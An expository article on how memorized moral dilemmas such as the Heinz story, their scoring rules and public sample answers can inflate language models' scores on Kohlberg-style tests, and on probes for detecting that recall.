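# Memorized moral dilemmas as a confound in tests of language models' moral development

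## The Heinz dilemma and the tests of moral development built on it

Moral development is the change in how people reason about right and wrong as they grow up. Psychologists usually measure it by telling people a short story about a hard choice, asking what the person in the story should do, and scoring the reasons they give. Researchers now put the same stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known story is the Heinz dilemma, which the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used in research that began with his 1958 doctoral thesis.

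In the Heinz dilemma, a woman in Europe is dying of cancer, and her doctors think one drug might save her. The drug is a form of radium that a druggist in the same town has discovered. He pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. The woman's husband, Heinz, tries everyone he knows but can borrow only about half the price. He asks the druggist to sell the drug for less or let him pay later. The druggist refuses because he discovered the drug and means to make money from it, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals it. The dilemma is whether he should have done so.

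Kohlberg cared more about why people answered yes or no than about which answer they gave. A young child may say that Heinz was wrong because people who steal get punished. Another may approve of the theft because Heinz asked first, took nothing big and "won't get punished", an answer quoted in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985). Both answers are at the bottom of Kohlberg's scale because they depend on what authorities permit. In the middle of the scale, one teenager supports the theft because no husband should stand by while his wife dies. Another opposes it because Heinz is not a thief, has tried everything within the law, and deserves no blame if she dies. Both judge Heinz by what people expect of a decent man. Near the top, a respondent may argue that the wife's right to live outranks property, regardless of the law. Another may argue that Heinz should not take the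 drug, because other patients may need it as badly and their lives count for as much as hers.

Kohlberg sorted such reasons into six stages, and grouped the stages in pairs into three levels.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Authorities allow it and nobody punishes it |
| Preconventional | 2 | It serves one's own interests, or it is a fair trade of favours |
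| Conventional | 3 | A good person with good motives would do it, as family and friends expect |
| Conventional | 4 | It respects the laws and duties that hold society together |
| Postconventional | 5 | It respects basic rights and fair procedures, which laws themselves ought to serve |
| Postconventional | 6 | It follows universal principles of justice that give every person's claim equal weight |

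People at different stages can use the same words. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both object that stealing is against the law, but the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what would happen to a society in which everyone broke laws for good reasons. Crain notes that people at stage 4 also speak of a "right to life", but they base it on the authority of their religion or social group, whereas people at stage 5 try to work out what any society ought to value. Kohlberg therefore warned against assigning a stage from vocabulary alone, and his method gives interviewers ways to probe the reasoning behind the words.

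### The Moral Judgment Interview

In Kohlberg's own test, the Moral Judgment Interview, an interviewer presents several dilemmas and asks open questions about each. The questions about Heinz include whether he had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. A trained scorer then scores the answers using a manual. *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Colby and Kohlberg, 1987) sets out the current version of the method, Standard Issue Scoring, in three equivalent forms, so that a researcher can retest the same person with different stories. Form A contains the Heinz story and one about Joe, a boy who has saved money for camp and whose father wants it for his own trip.

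The scorer first sorts the respondent's arguments by issue, meaning the value each argument defends. The six issues are life, law, conscience, punishment, contract and authority. The main conflict in the Heinz story is between life and law, so reasons for stealing usually fall under life and reasons against it under law.

The scorer then matches each argument to the closest criterion judgment in the manual and gives it that judgment's stage. Criterion judgments are specimen arguments, listed by issue, that have already been assigned a stage. *Layers of Structure* (Dawson, 2001), an article published by the Jean Piaget Society, puts their number at 219 for Form A alone. Suppose a woman says that Heinz should steal because a loving husband would, and then adds that he should still stand trial because a society in which people pick which laws to obey cannot last. Her first argument resembles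 stage 3 material on life, and her second resembles stage 4 material on law.

Finally, the scorer combines the matches across issues and dilemmas into one overall stage. This can be a half-step, so the woman in this example might score at stage 3/4 if the rest of her interview followed the same pattern. Researchers who need a finer measure use a continuous version, the moral maturity score.

Kohlberg and his colleagues found nobody who reasoned consistently at stage 6, and Kohlberg came to think that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from stage 5. He removed stage 6 from the scoring manual, kept it as a theoretical stage, and scored all postconventional answers as stage 5. *Measuring Moral Judgment*, Elm and Weber's 1994 comparison of the two main tests, describes merging the two stages as the general practice.

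Kohlberg meant the criterion judgments to reflect the structure of a speaker's reasoning, such as how wide a social perspective the speaker takes. But he and his colleagues wrote them in terms of what a particular group of boys had said in interviews, and Dawson points out that a scorer can match an argument to the manual without analysing its structure. Two of the expert scorers she interviewed, both former students of Kohlberg's, put the manual aside and worked directly from the structural criteria behind it.

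For human respondents, Kohlberg's scores mostly agree with scores that ignore moral content and are based only on how abstract the concepts are and how the argument connects them. Dawson reports an analysis that compared the two scoring systems on 378 interviews with respondents aged 5 to 86. After correction for measurement error, the scores correlated at 0.92. Agreement was weaker at the lower stages, where Dawson thinks Kohlberg drew the boundaries badly, partly because his youngest interviewees were already ten. The high correlation is some support for Kohlberg's scoring manual, though it comes from people who had composed their own answers.

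### The Defining Issues Test

Interviews are slow and depend on people's ability to explain their own thinking. In the 1970s, James Rest, a psychologist with long ties to Kohlberg's group at Harvard, developed a written alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). According to Thoma (2023), all the stories in the original DIT came from Kohlberg's work, and Rest derived the test's items from answers people had given in Kohlberg's interviews.

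The first version, DIT-1, has six stories. One is the Heinz dilemma. The others are about an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, a headteacher who might close a controversial student newspaper, a doctor who might give a suffering patient a fatal dose of painkiller, an employer in a prejudiced town who might hire a minority applicant, and students who want to occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War. A later version, DIT-2, has five stories and replaces Heinz with a father who considers stealing food from a rich man's warehouse for his starving family.

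For each story, the respondent first says whether the character should act, or answers "can't decide". The respondent then rates 12 short considerations by how much they matter to the decision, on a five-point scale from great importance to none, and finally ranks the four most important.

Most of the considerations represent one of Kohlberg's stages. They are deliberately written as fragments of arguments because, according to *About the DIT*, a page from the University of Alabama centre that now runs the test, people who already reason in the way a fragment suggests will recognise it, fill in the rest and rate it highly, while others will find it odd or unconvincing and move on.

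A few items are meaningless sentences in lofty language. They are included as a reliability check, because someone who ranks them highly is probably responding to their tone rather than their meaning. The centre also checks for random answering, missing data and failure to distinguish between items. It adds up the results and excludes respondents whose total passes a fixed limit. A few other items express an anti-establishment attitude and do not count towards the main score.

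That main score is the P-score, which measures how highly a respondent ranks postconventional considerations, those of stages 5 and 6. A postconventional item earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and every other item earns nothing. For one story the formula is

P = 10 × (4s₁ + 3s₂ + 2s₃ + s₄)

where s₁ is 1 if the top-ranked item is postconventional and 0 if it is not, and likewise for the other three places. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, give the example of a respondent who ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 in that order, where only items 12 and 3 are postconventional. First place earns 4 points and third place earns 2, so the score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The average over all the stories is the score for the test.

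Drawing on earlier surveys of people who took the DIT, Tanmay and colleagues give these reference values:

| Group | Typical P-score |
|---|---|
| Junior high school pupils | about 20 |
| Senior high school pupils | about 30 |
| College students and average adults | 40 to 46 |
| Graduate students | 53 to 63 |

The highest possible score on Heinz is 90, because only three of its 12 items are postconventional and a respondent who ranks all three at the top gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points. Ranking the items at random gives an expected score equal to the percentage of items that are postconventional, which is 25 for Heinz and about 33 for a story with four such items. Junior high school pupils score below chance because they prefer considerations from lower stages. A respondent who understood nothing and ranked at random would score close to a senior high school pupil, which is one reason the reliability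 checks matter so much.

According to the test's own centre at the University of Alabama, a newer index, N2, has largely replaced the P-score. N2 keeps the ranking of postconventional items and adds the gap between a respondent's ratings of those items and their ratings of items about personal interest. In the centre's comparisons, N2 separates groups more sharply than the P-score does. Tanmay and colleagues nonetheless used the P-score for the models they tested.

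Neither the P-score nor the interview's stage score counts the verdict on Heinz, but in practice verdicts and reasons are less independent than the scoring rules suggest. Carpendale (1990), in *Selfish Incentive, Moral Choice, and Moral Justification*, describes evidence from Kohlberg and a colleague, Daniel Candee, that people at stage 5 mostly agree on the right course of action. He also cites a study of capital punishment in which arguments against it scored higher than arguments for it. Rest's group found a similar pattern on the DIT, where the political scientists and philosophers who earned the highest P-scores also tended to choose the same actions. A respondent who knows which verdict high scorers usually give therefore knows something about the reasons that go with it.

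### What "development" adds to a score

A P-score of 55 records how one respondent ranked some items on one occasion. Calling it a measure of development assumes that people pass through the stages in a fixed order as they age, so that a higher score marks a later point in that order.

Kohlberg first compared children of different ages and found the lower stages mostly among the youngest. This is weak evidence that each child moves through the stages in order, since the comparison did not follow any child over time. When researchers followed the same teenagers over several years, some seemed to skip a stage and some went backwards. Kohlberg responded by rewriting the scoring system. He and his colleagues built the new manual from interviews with seven boys they had followed for 20 years.

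A sceptic could fairly say that Kohlberg revised his scoring manual until it gave the results his theory predicted. The better evidence comes from 51 other boys in the original study, whose interviews were not used to develop the manual. Crain reports that none of them skipped a stage and only about 6 percent showed signs of regressing. Four other longitudinal studies found similar results, although regression was more common in two of them, at up to 15 percent. The stricter manual also made high scores rare. Stage 4 became dominant only when participants were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common.

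Evidence that the DIT's stages form a sequence is mixed. Davison, Robbins and Swanson (1978), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgments*, found that the test's reasons fell largely in Kohlberg's order and that the people who favoured them fell in order of age. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated the analysis with 234 people in three age groups, including a more representative sample of adults, and found no clear ordering of the stages.

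DIT scores do rise over time. The University of Alabama cites a ten-year study that found significant gains, and a review of a dozen studies in which college students gained about 0.8 of a standard deviation between their first year and their last. It also attributes between 30 and 50 percent of the variation in scores to level of education, in samples that range from junior high school students to people with doctorates. Much of the growth is therefore associated with schooling, and the evidence supports a general upward trend better than it supports six distinct stages.

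If stages are general patterns of thought, a person should also reason at roughly the same stage from story to story. Crain reports that Kohlberg's subjects scored at their main stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. Carpendale found eight studies that used the current scoring system to compare Kohlberg's dilemmas with other ones. Three supported a consistent stage. In the other five, people scored significantly lower on the dilemmas that weren't Kohlberg's. In his own experiment, 40 men answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and one about selling defective goods, where honesty about the defects lowered the price they could charge. They reasoned at a lower level about the sale than about Kohlberg's dilemmas.

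Carpendale argued that people have several stages of reasoning available and use the ones that suit the situation, including the ones that excuse what they would like to do. Kohlberg replied that his interview measures competence, the best reasoning a person can produce, and that some circumstances lower performance below that level. On either account, human scores can fall when the story changes, even if no one has memorized the test. If a language model does well on Heinz and worse on a new story, it may have relied on recall for Heinz, or the new story may elicit lower-stage reasons from anyone.

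According to Tanmay and colleagues, Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, earlier called the Moral Judgment Test, builds on Kohlberg's theory but measures how consistently a person applies the same moral value across dilemmas. It does not assign a stage.

Critics have also attacked the theory more broadly. Adults in isolated villages rarely score above stage 3, which may mean that the higher stages reflect city life and Western individualism more than maturity. Kohlberg's original subjects were all boys, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that a scale built on their answers favours justice over care and so undervalues the way many women reason. Elm and Weber think that later research largely answered both criticisms, citing a review that supported the sequence across cultures and several studies that supported its use with both sexes. Jonathan Haidt argues that people often reach moral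 verdicts by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, both tests measure skill at justification. These disputes remain unsettled, and they all apply to a language model's stage score too.

A language model's training also differs from a schoolchild's experience. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, which very probably includes the Heinz story and textbook commentary on it. They then use people's judgments of which answers are better to make the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Heinz is therefore a canonical dilemma, meaning one so widely reprinted and discussed that a model has very probably been trained on it.

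## How familiarity with a dilemma can distort a stage score

A language model that does well on the Heinz dilemma may be relying on learned knowledge of the story's text, the scoring rules, sample answers for each stage, or other people's commentary on the story, or on a learned habit of discussing moral questions in a principled tone. Each raises the score in a different way, so a researcher who removes one may not remove the others.

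### Five things a model may have learned

Of what a model may have memorized about the Heinz dilemma, the text of the story is probably the least useful for answering it. Item recall, a model's ability to reproduce or complete a test item from memory, supplies the druggist, the $200 and the $2,000 but no argument for or against the theft. The text matters mostly because of what tends to follow it in print. If the story usually precedes a discussion of Kohlberg in the training data, the story alone may prompt the kind of answer those discussions contain.

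Scoring knowledge, a model's knowledge of which answers earn which score, can be used even on dilemmas the model has never seen. Kohlberg's stages are general, so a model that knows answers citing prison score low and answers citing rights score high can apply this to any story. A new dilemma therefore prevents item recall but doesn't remove scoring knowledge.

Published sample answers affect the Moral Judgment Interview most directly, because its scorer compares responses with sample arguments. If a respondent repeats a published stage 5 argument nearly word for word, the response will match very closely, and the transcript will look the same whether the respondent worked the argument out or remembered it. Follow-up questions help somewhat, since the respondent may have memorized only a sentence or two, but the follow-up questions about Heinz are also public.

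Commentary means textbook chapters, lecture notes and essays by Kohlberg's critics. Even when it doesn't label arguments by stage, it shows which considerations educated writers take seriously, such as the druggist's claim to a return on his discovery. It also often explains that the test scores the reasons given rather than the verdict, which is useful for a test-taker to know.

A test is contaminated when a model's training data includes the dilemma, the scoring rules or sample answers, and these can affect the result. Commentary on the dilemma also counts to the extent that it contains arguments a scorer would credit.

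A principled tone can also come from preference training, which uses people's judgments of answers. If those people tend to like answers that mention rights, weigh both sides and appeal to fairness, the model may learn to talk that way about any moral question, serious or trivial. Its answer to the Heinz story would then look like stage 5. This isn't contamination, because it could happen even if the training data contained no Heinz story, scoring manual or specimen answers. It can still lead to the same score, though, and using a new story doesn't prevent it. It isn't obviously a distortion either, because a model that developers have rewarded for giving good reasons, and that gives them consistently across cases, has arguably acquired what the test is meant to measure, but the score is misleading if the model has learned the tone without the reasons.

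Evidence on that point is thin. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the research, argues that models have learned what defensible moral conclusions sound like without acquiring the process that produces them in people. It cites MoReBench, a benchmark that scores moral reasoning against detailed criteria written by experts. Models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm and 41.5% on those about logic. The overview also suggests that models lean towards utilitarian and duty-based ethical theories, likely because of preference training. This is a conjecture. Giving one model the same moral test before and after preference training could provide stronger support, but the overview reports no such comparison.

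Some people adopt the tone of sophisticated moral reasoning without having the reasons. This is why Kohlberg warned against scoring answers by their vocabulary, and why the Defining Issues Test includes items that sound lofty but mean nothing. Both precautions apply to language models for the same reason.

### What is public and what is under licence

Wikipedia's article on the Heinz dilemma gives the whole story, followed by a table of twelve short sample answers, one for stealing and one against it at each of the six stages. One of the stage 6 answers puts the value of saving a life above another person's property rights. A language model that repeated this answer in an interview would probably earn a postconventional score for it, even if that page were its only source. Kohlberg's full scoring manual is also published as a book, but usually only the developer could find out whether a given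 model was trained on it.

Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT) is proprietary, and researchers who use it rely on the University of Alabama centre for scoring. So a model may have memorized the Heinz story without having been trained on the 12 considerations that accompany it in the DIT, or on the key that assigns each consideration to a stage. Testing whether a model recalls the story is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has memorized the test.

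The licence does not keep every DIT item out of print. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), a journal article, quotes two of the Heinz considerations to explain an index: whether "a community's laws are going to be upheld", and whether it is only natural for a loving husband to steal for his wife. A model could also do well without having seen the items. Anyone who has read a summary of Kohlberg's stages can place the remark about community laws at stage 4 and the one about the loving husband at stage 3. Because the items come from Kohlberg's interviews, they also resemble the published sample answers. Knowing how such answers are scored may well be enough to pick out the postconventional items. Finding that a model cannot recite the DIT's items would therefore be reassuring about item recall, but it would not rule out that the model used its knowledge of the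 scoring.

### The argument from contamination

The case against stage scores on canonical dilemmas has three premises:

1. A stage score is evidence of moral reasoning only if recall would not have produced the same score.
2. The stories, the sample answers and the scoring rules are in public text of the kind that developers use for training.
3. A model can use this material to answer without reasoning about the case.

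The conclusion is that a high score on a canonical dilemma does little to distinguish a model that reasons from one that recalls.

The requirement that recall would not have produced the score is too strict. A score supports reasoning to the extent that reasoning makes the score more likely than recall does. If recall would produce a stage 5 answer only half as often as reasoning would, a stage 5 answer is still some evidence of reasoning.

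The point about public text establishes that a model was exposed to a dilemma, but not that it can recall it. Developers filter their training data, and a page that a model has trained on may have no detectable effect on its answers. These objections are weak for the Heinz dilemma, because the story appears in so many places, but fairly strong for a dilemma that appeared once in the appendix of a journal article. In either case, researchers can test recall by asking a model to complete the story and seeing how far it gets.

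A model that can recall a dilemma and the standard replies to it may not have relied on recall in a given answer. A moral philosopher can recite the Heinz dilemma and most of the standard replies, and can also think about it. Telling recall from reasoning would require checking whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that determine its verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found none that had investigated this.

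A more difficult objection is that people also learn moral reasoning from texts. Rest and his colleagues cite a review of more than 50 teaching experiments in which classes that discussed dilemmas gained an average of 0.41 of a standard deviation on the DIT, against 0.09 for comparison groups. They count this in the test's favour because a measure of moral development should respond to moral education. Nobody accuses a student of cheating when an ethics seminar moves her from stage 4 to stage 5, so it is unclear why learning its arguments by reading should count against a model.

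Learning moral reasoning from text shouldn't in itself disqualify a model's stage score, but it matters how far that learning extends beyond the cases studied. A student who understands why rights can outrank laws will apply that idea to cases the seminar never mentioned, whereas one who has memorized twelve sample answers to the Heinz dilemma will do well on that dilemma but not necessarily on others. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the teaching experiments in which students practised on dilemmas and were then tested on dilemmas, since some of their gain may be due to practice. A model's score on the Heinz dilemma remains doubtful because that is where understanding and memorizing are hardest to tell apart.

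The revised argument removes a reason to credit a model with mature moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model reasons badly. A model that had perfectly memorized Kohlberg's scoring manual might also be an excellent moral reasoner, but its score on the Heinz dilemma would not show whether it was.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio makes the comparative version of the argument exact. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a model is either competent, meaning that it reasons about the case in front of it, or reciting, meaning that it relies on remembered material. For a stage 5 answer the ratio is

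LR = P(stage 5 answer | competent) ÷ P(stage 5 answer | reciting)

If both kinds of model give a stage 5 answer to Heinz 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1, so the answer does not help distinguish between them. Asking about Heinz a thousand times would not help either, because the ratios multiplied together would still equal 1.

On a dilemma that neither model has seen, the competent model would still give a stage 5 answer 90% of the time, and the reciting model would give one 40% of the time, by luck and by adapting what it remembers. Each stage 5 answer would then favour competence by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, and four independent ones would favour it by a factor of 2.25⁴, or about 26.

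How much four such answers are worth depends heavily on the assumed rates, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Dilemma and assumption | Competent model | Reciting model | Ratio for one answer | Ratio for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Unseen dilemma | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 25.6 |
| Unseen dilemma that elicits lower-stage reasons from everyone | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 9.4 |
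| Unseen dilemma, with a reciting model that also has the principled tone | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 1.6 |

The 70% row allows for a drop like the one Carpendale found in people. The bottom row is more worrying. If preference training has given a model a tone that scorers mistake for stage 5 reasoning, testing with four new dilemmas is barely better than testing with Heinz, and only stricter scoring can fix the problem.

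Failures are also informative. On the unseen dilemma in the second row, a competent model misses stage 5 in 10% of attempts and a reciting model in 60%, so a single miss favours recitation by a factor of six. Three stage 5 answers and one miss together favour competence by a factor of only about 1.9. A researcher who reports only the successes omits the strongest single piece of evidence among the four answers.

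The figure of 26 also requires the four answers to be independent. If all four stories set a life against a law, with a desperate relative and an unhelpful official in each, a model might answer them all with one memorized template. In the extreme case, where the template works on all of them or none, four answers provide no more evidence than one. The same problem clearly arises when one model answers the same story four times.

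A likelihood ratio updates a prior opinion, so people may disagree about the same results simply because they started with different opinions. After four stage 5 answers, someone who began at even odds would be about 96% confident in the model's competence, while someone who began by thinking recitation ten times as likely as competence would be about 72% confident.

### Faking on the Defining Issues Test

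Psychologists faced a similar problem with human respondents in the 1970s. If people could get a high score on the DIT by pretending, the score would be poor evidence of how they actually reason.

Early results favoured the test. McGeorge (1975) instructed people to answer the DIT with either the lowest or the highest possible level of moral judgment. They lowered their postconventional scores but could not raise them. Rest took this as evidence that the test measures development. In his view, people can recognise and imitate reasoning they have outgrown, but cannot see what makes a more advanced argument better. Hau, in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, reported the same ceiling among Chinese junior high school students, who could not fake a high score when asked to answer as a person with high principles of justice would.

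Yussen (1976) asked people to answer as they imagined an average philosopher would, and their postconventional scores went up. Rest replied that the participants had associated the abstract wording of the high-scoring items with philosophers, without understanding why those items were superior. That may be right, but it is an odd defence, since Rest is conceding that people can pick out those items by how they sound.

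Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1983. They suspected that the difference between stage 4 and postconventional reasoning was largely a difference between conservative and liberal politics. Participants who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing took the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical. When they answered as themselves, the left-wing participants had the highest postconventional scores and the right-wing participants had the highest stage 4 scores. In the radical role, all three groups raised their postconventional scores to the same level, and in the conservative role, all three lowered them to the same level. People who ordinarily reasoned at stage 4 could evidently produce postconventional answers when asked to play a radical, but chose not to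 when speaking for themselves.

*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* reports a similar experiment in a different political culture. Seventy-five politically active students and graduates completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one. The paper presents the results as support for Emler's view.

In defense of the test, Thornton and Thornton (1983) argued that the right-wing participants need not have understood the postconventional items. They could have picked them out by their fancy, rather vague wording or their hint of impatience with the existing order. Emler returned to the subject with two new colleagues in 1998, and Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) answered them from Rest's side in *What does the DIT measure?* They accepted that a change in how people approach the test can change their scores, and that moral and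 political judgment overlap. But they denied that such experiments give direct evidence about the test's validity, because a score obtained by playing a role reveals little about scores obtained by answering honestly. Rest and his colleagues add that DIT scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, but that two things can correlate without being the same, as height and weight do. They also note that DIT scores predict other outcomes even after allowing for political attitudes.

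This is a reasonable defence of the DIT for people, since most people who take the test have no particular reason to play a radical. It applies poorly to language models, because training shapes how a model ordinarily answers, and nobody can assume that those answers are equivalent to a person's honest ones. Whether Emler's participants were guided by political knowledge or by fancy wording also matters little for testing models, because either way they got a postconventional score without reasoning that way on their own behalf.

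These experiments suggest that the instructions had different effects because people told only to do as well as possible had to guess what the test counted as good, while those told to be a philosopher or a radical had a familiar voice to imitate. An experiment on a rival questionnaire, Robert Hogan's Survey of Ethical Attitudes, is consistent with this. When Meehan, Woll and Abbott (1979) asked participants to make a good impression, 12 raised their scores, 8 lowered them and 5 stayed the same. When they asked participants to pose as applicants to a conservative or a liberal organisation, scores moved consistently in the expected direction. Unlike McGeorge's respondents, a language model that has read descriptions of the six stages doesn't have to guess what "highest" means.

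### Recognising an argument and producing one

Both of the main tests depend on an assumption, based on people, about which tasks are hard. In research that led to the DIT, Rest found that people tended to prefer the most advanced reasoning they could understand over the reasoning they normally used. They often preferred arguments they showed no sign of understanding. He considered whether the abstract language had attracted them, but admitted that his data could not settle the question.

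The DIT makes use of this gap. Producing a line of reasoning from scratch is harder than picking one out, just as recalling an old telephone number is harder than spotting it in a list of five. Rest and his colleagues, who give that example, use this difference to explain why postconventional reasoning is common on the DIT and rare in Kohlberg's interviews. Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, argue that people know more than they can say, and that the interview rewards an ability to explain oneself that comes more from training in moral philosophy than from everyday life. Kohlberg was never quite persuaded and teased the DIT's users about alchemy. Thoma recalls that the field at first regarded the test as "quick and dirty".

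For a human respondent, a fluent stage 5 argument in an interview is strong evidence, because few people can produce one and hardly anyone does so by accident. It is weaker evidence for a language model, which is trained to produce fluent text on data that includes much of the philosophy Narvaez and Bock's respondents lacked. A model can easily produce an articulate defence of Heinz in terms of rights and social contracts. So although the interview may be harder than the DIT for people, it may be easier for models to pass by imitation, particularly since its specimen answers for Heinz are public and most of the DIT's items are not.

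The DIT has its own weakness because its items are fragments that respondents have to complete from memory. Rest and his colleagues assume that people do this using their own way of thinking about society, but a model could equally use a textbook's account of how people at stage 5 think.

### How common fixed test cases are

Most research on the ethics of language models runs some risk of contamination. Snoswell and his colleagues searched the literature between March and July 2025 and found 69 papers that tested models' ethical competence, the earliest from 2020. Of these, 66 used static datasets, whose test cases stay the same throughout the evaluation. These ranged from eight vignettes on medical ethics to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. Thirty-seven of the papers used artificial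 dilemmas, 14 used real-life cases, and seven used established psychological tests, including the DIT.

Snoswell and colleagues consider reliance on static datasets a problem because newer models may have trained on them. They did not measure whether any model had, so the 66 papers that used fixed test cases were not necessarily affected. A fixed set of new dilemmas works well until someone publishes it and a developer collects it. The risk grows with time, so the same set may be a fair test of a model from 2023 and a poor test of one from 2026. The risk also varies widely among the 66 papers. The Heinz dilemma was in textbooks decades before the first language model, while eight medical vignettes written for a single study are less likely to be in a model's training data, at least at first. The survey mentions three projects, published in 2024 and 2025, that avoid the problem by generating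 new dilemmas at the time of testing.

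## Testing whether a model recalls the dilemmas and their scoring

How much contamination matters for a given model depends partly on what that model can recall, which researchers can test. But nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models recall the Heinz story, the DIT's considerations or Kohlberg's scoring manual. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, put Heinz and five other well-known dilemmas to 13 models and scored the answers by stage, but they report no test of recall. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) includes a contamination experiment that compares answers to three versions of the trolley problem, but answers can change between versions for reasons other than memory.

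Tools for testing this kind of recall exist. Researchers built most of them to find out whether models had memorized benchmark questions or books, and one group has applied several to psychological questionnaires.

### Probes for the text

The simplest probe is to give a model the opening of a text and ask it for the rest. For the Heinz dilemma, the opening could stop where the doctors think one drug might save the woman. If the model continues with a form of radium, a druggist in the same town, $200 and $2,000, the story was almost certainly in its training data, because nothing in the opening implies those details.

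*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) compares how a model continues the same opening under two prompts. One names the dataset the passage comes from and asks the model to finish the passage exactly as it appears there. The other asks only for a continuation. If naming the source brings the continuation closer to the original, the model has probably connected the text with its source. A prompt that gives only a dilemma's name tests the same connection.

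Continuing a text correctly is strong evidence that a model recalls it, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. According to *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey of detection methods, models generally need to see a text repeatedly in training before they can reproduce it word for word, and they do better if they are larger or given a longer opening. A model may also decline to try. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, reports a test in which three leading models received the first 35% of each question, with and without the exam's name and year. The models mostly refused or wrote loose continuations. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence that memorized questions drive its scores, which is fair, although the refusals reveal little about what the models had memorized.

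A second kind of probe is to hide a word and ask the model to restore it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a character's name from passages of books. GPT-4 restored the name very often for popular books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The choice of word matters because anyone can work out that Heinz is trying to save his "wife", but a reader who does not know the story has no reason to guess "radium".

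A similar test, which asks the model to restore a hidden answer option, has had mixed results. The same survey reports that OpenAI models exactly restored more than half of the hidden options in one multiple-choice benchmark. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), however, the models' success rates were too low and too similar to show which models were contaminated.

Researchers can also show a model several near-identical wordings of a dilemma and ask which is the original. The quiz in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) has five options, including "none of the provided options". This format suits models that refuse to recite text, since they only have to pick a letter.

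In the quiz, a model could pick the original wording of the Heinz story because it fits better than the alternatives, even if the model has not memorized it. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) replaced one word in each of 92 sentences from novels with a near-synonym and checked that the altered sentences did not occur in the models' main training corpus. The original was easier for the models to predict in at least 92% of pairs, but the advantage was about the same, within the noise, for sentences that had occurred once in the corpus as for those that had occurred a hundred times. The most likely explanation is that the novelist's word fitted better. A quiz about Heinz therefore needs a parallel quiz about a story the model cannot have seen.

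Researchers can also show a model the item and ask where it comes from. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses such a question to filter out dilemmas that a model recognises. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. They asked models to identify a picture, tell a story about it, and then explain its purpose and history. They looked for answers that an intelligent viewer could not give from the picture alone. Google's Gemini named the test, gave the card's number and listed its usual interpretations.

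That is good evidence of recognition, but only for one picture. The printed reply also mentions GenPT, the method Wang and colleagues were developing at the time, so Gemini probably had information about their project when it answered. A recall test should ask each question in a new conversation, on an account with no stored history.

### Five measures on four questionnaires

None of these text probes tests whether a model knows the scoring. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested memory of both text and scoring in 21 models from six families. They used four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory on personality, the Portrait Values Questionnaire on personal values, the Short Dark Triad on manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on the weight people give to care, fairness,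 loyalty, authority and purity. They ran every test three times and averaged the results.

Two of their five measures concern the text:

- **Semantic memorization.** The prompt gives the questionnaire's name and an item's number, and the model has to write the item. Software converts the reply and the real item into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the lists. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. Han and colleagues left out refusals.
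- **Key information memorization.** The model has to restore the most informative word in an item, which a psychology expert has chosen and hidden. The score is the share of words it gets right.

The other three concern scoring:

- **Item–dimension mapping.** The model sees an item and a list of traits, and has to say which trait the item measures. The score, called F1, combines how many of the items a model assigns to a trait belong there with how many of that trait's items it finds. It runs from 0 to 1.
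- **Option–score mapping.** The model has to give the number of points that each possible answer earns. Some items count in reverse. Agreeing that one is "reserved", for example, lowers the score for extraversion. The measure is the average error in points.
- **Target score matching.** The model has to choose the answer that earns a requested score, which is the lowest, the middle or the highest on the scale. The measure is again the average error.

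| Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memorization (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a general description of the trait |
| Key information memorization (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No known uncontaminated model |
| Item–dimension mapping (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20, from guessing among five traits |
| Option–score mapping (error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60, from guessing on a five-point scale |
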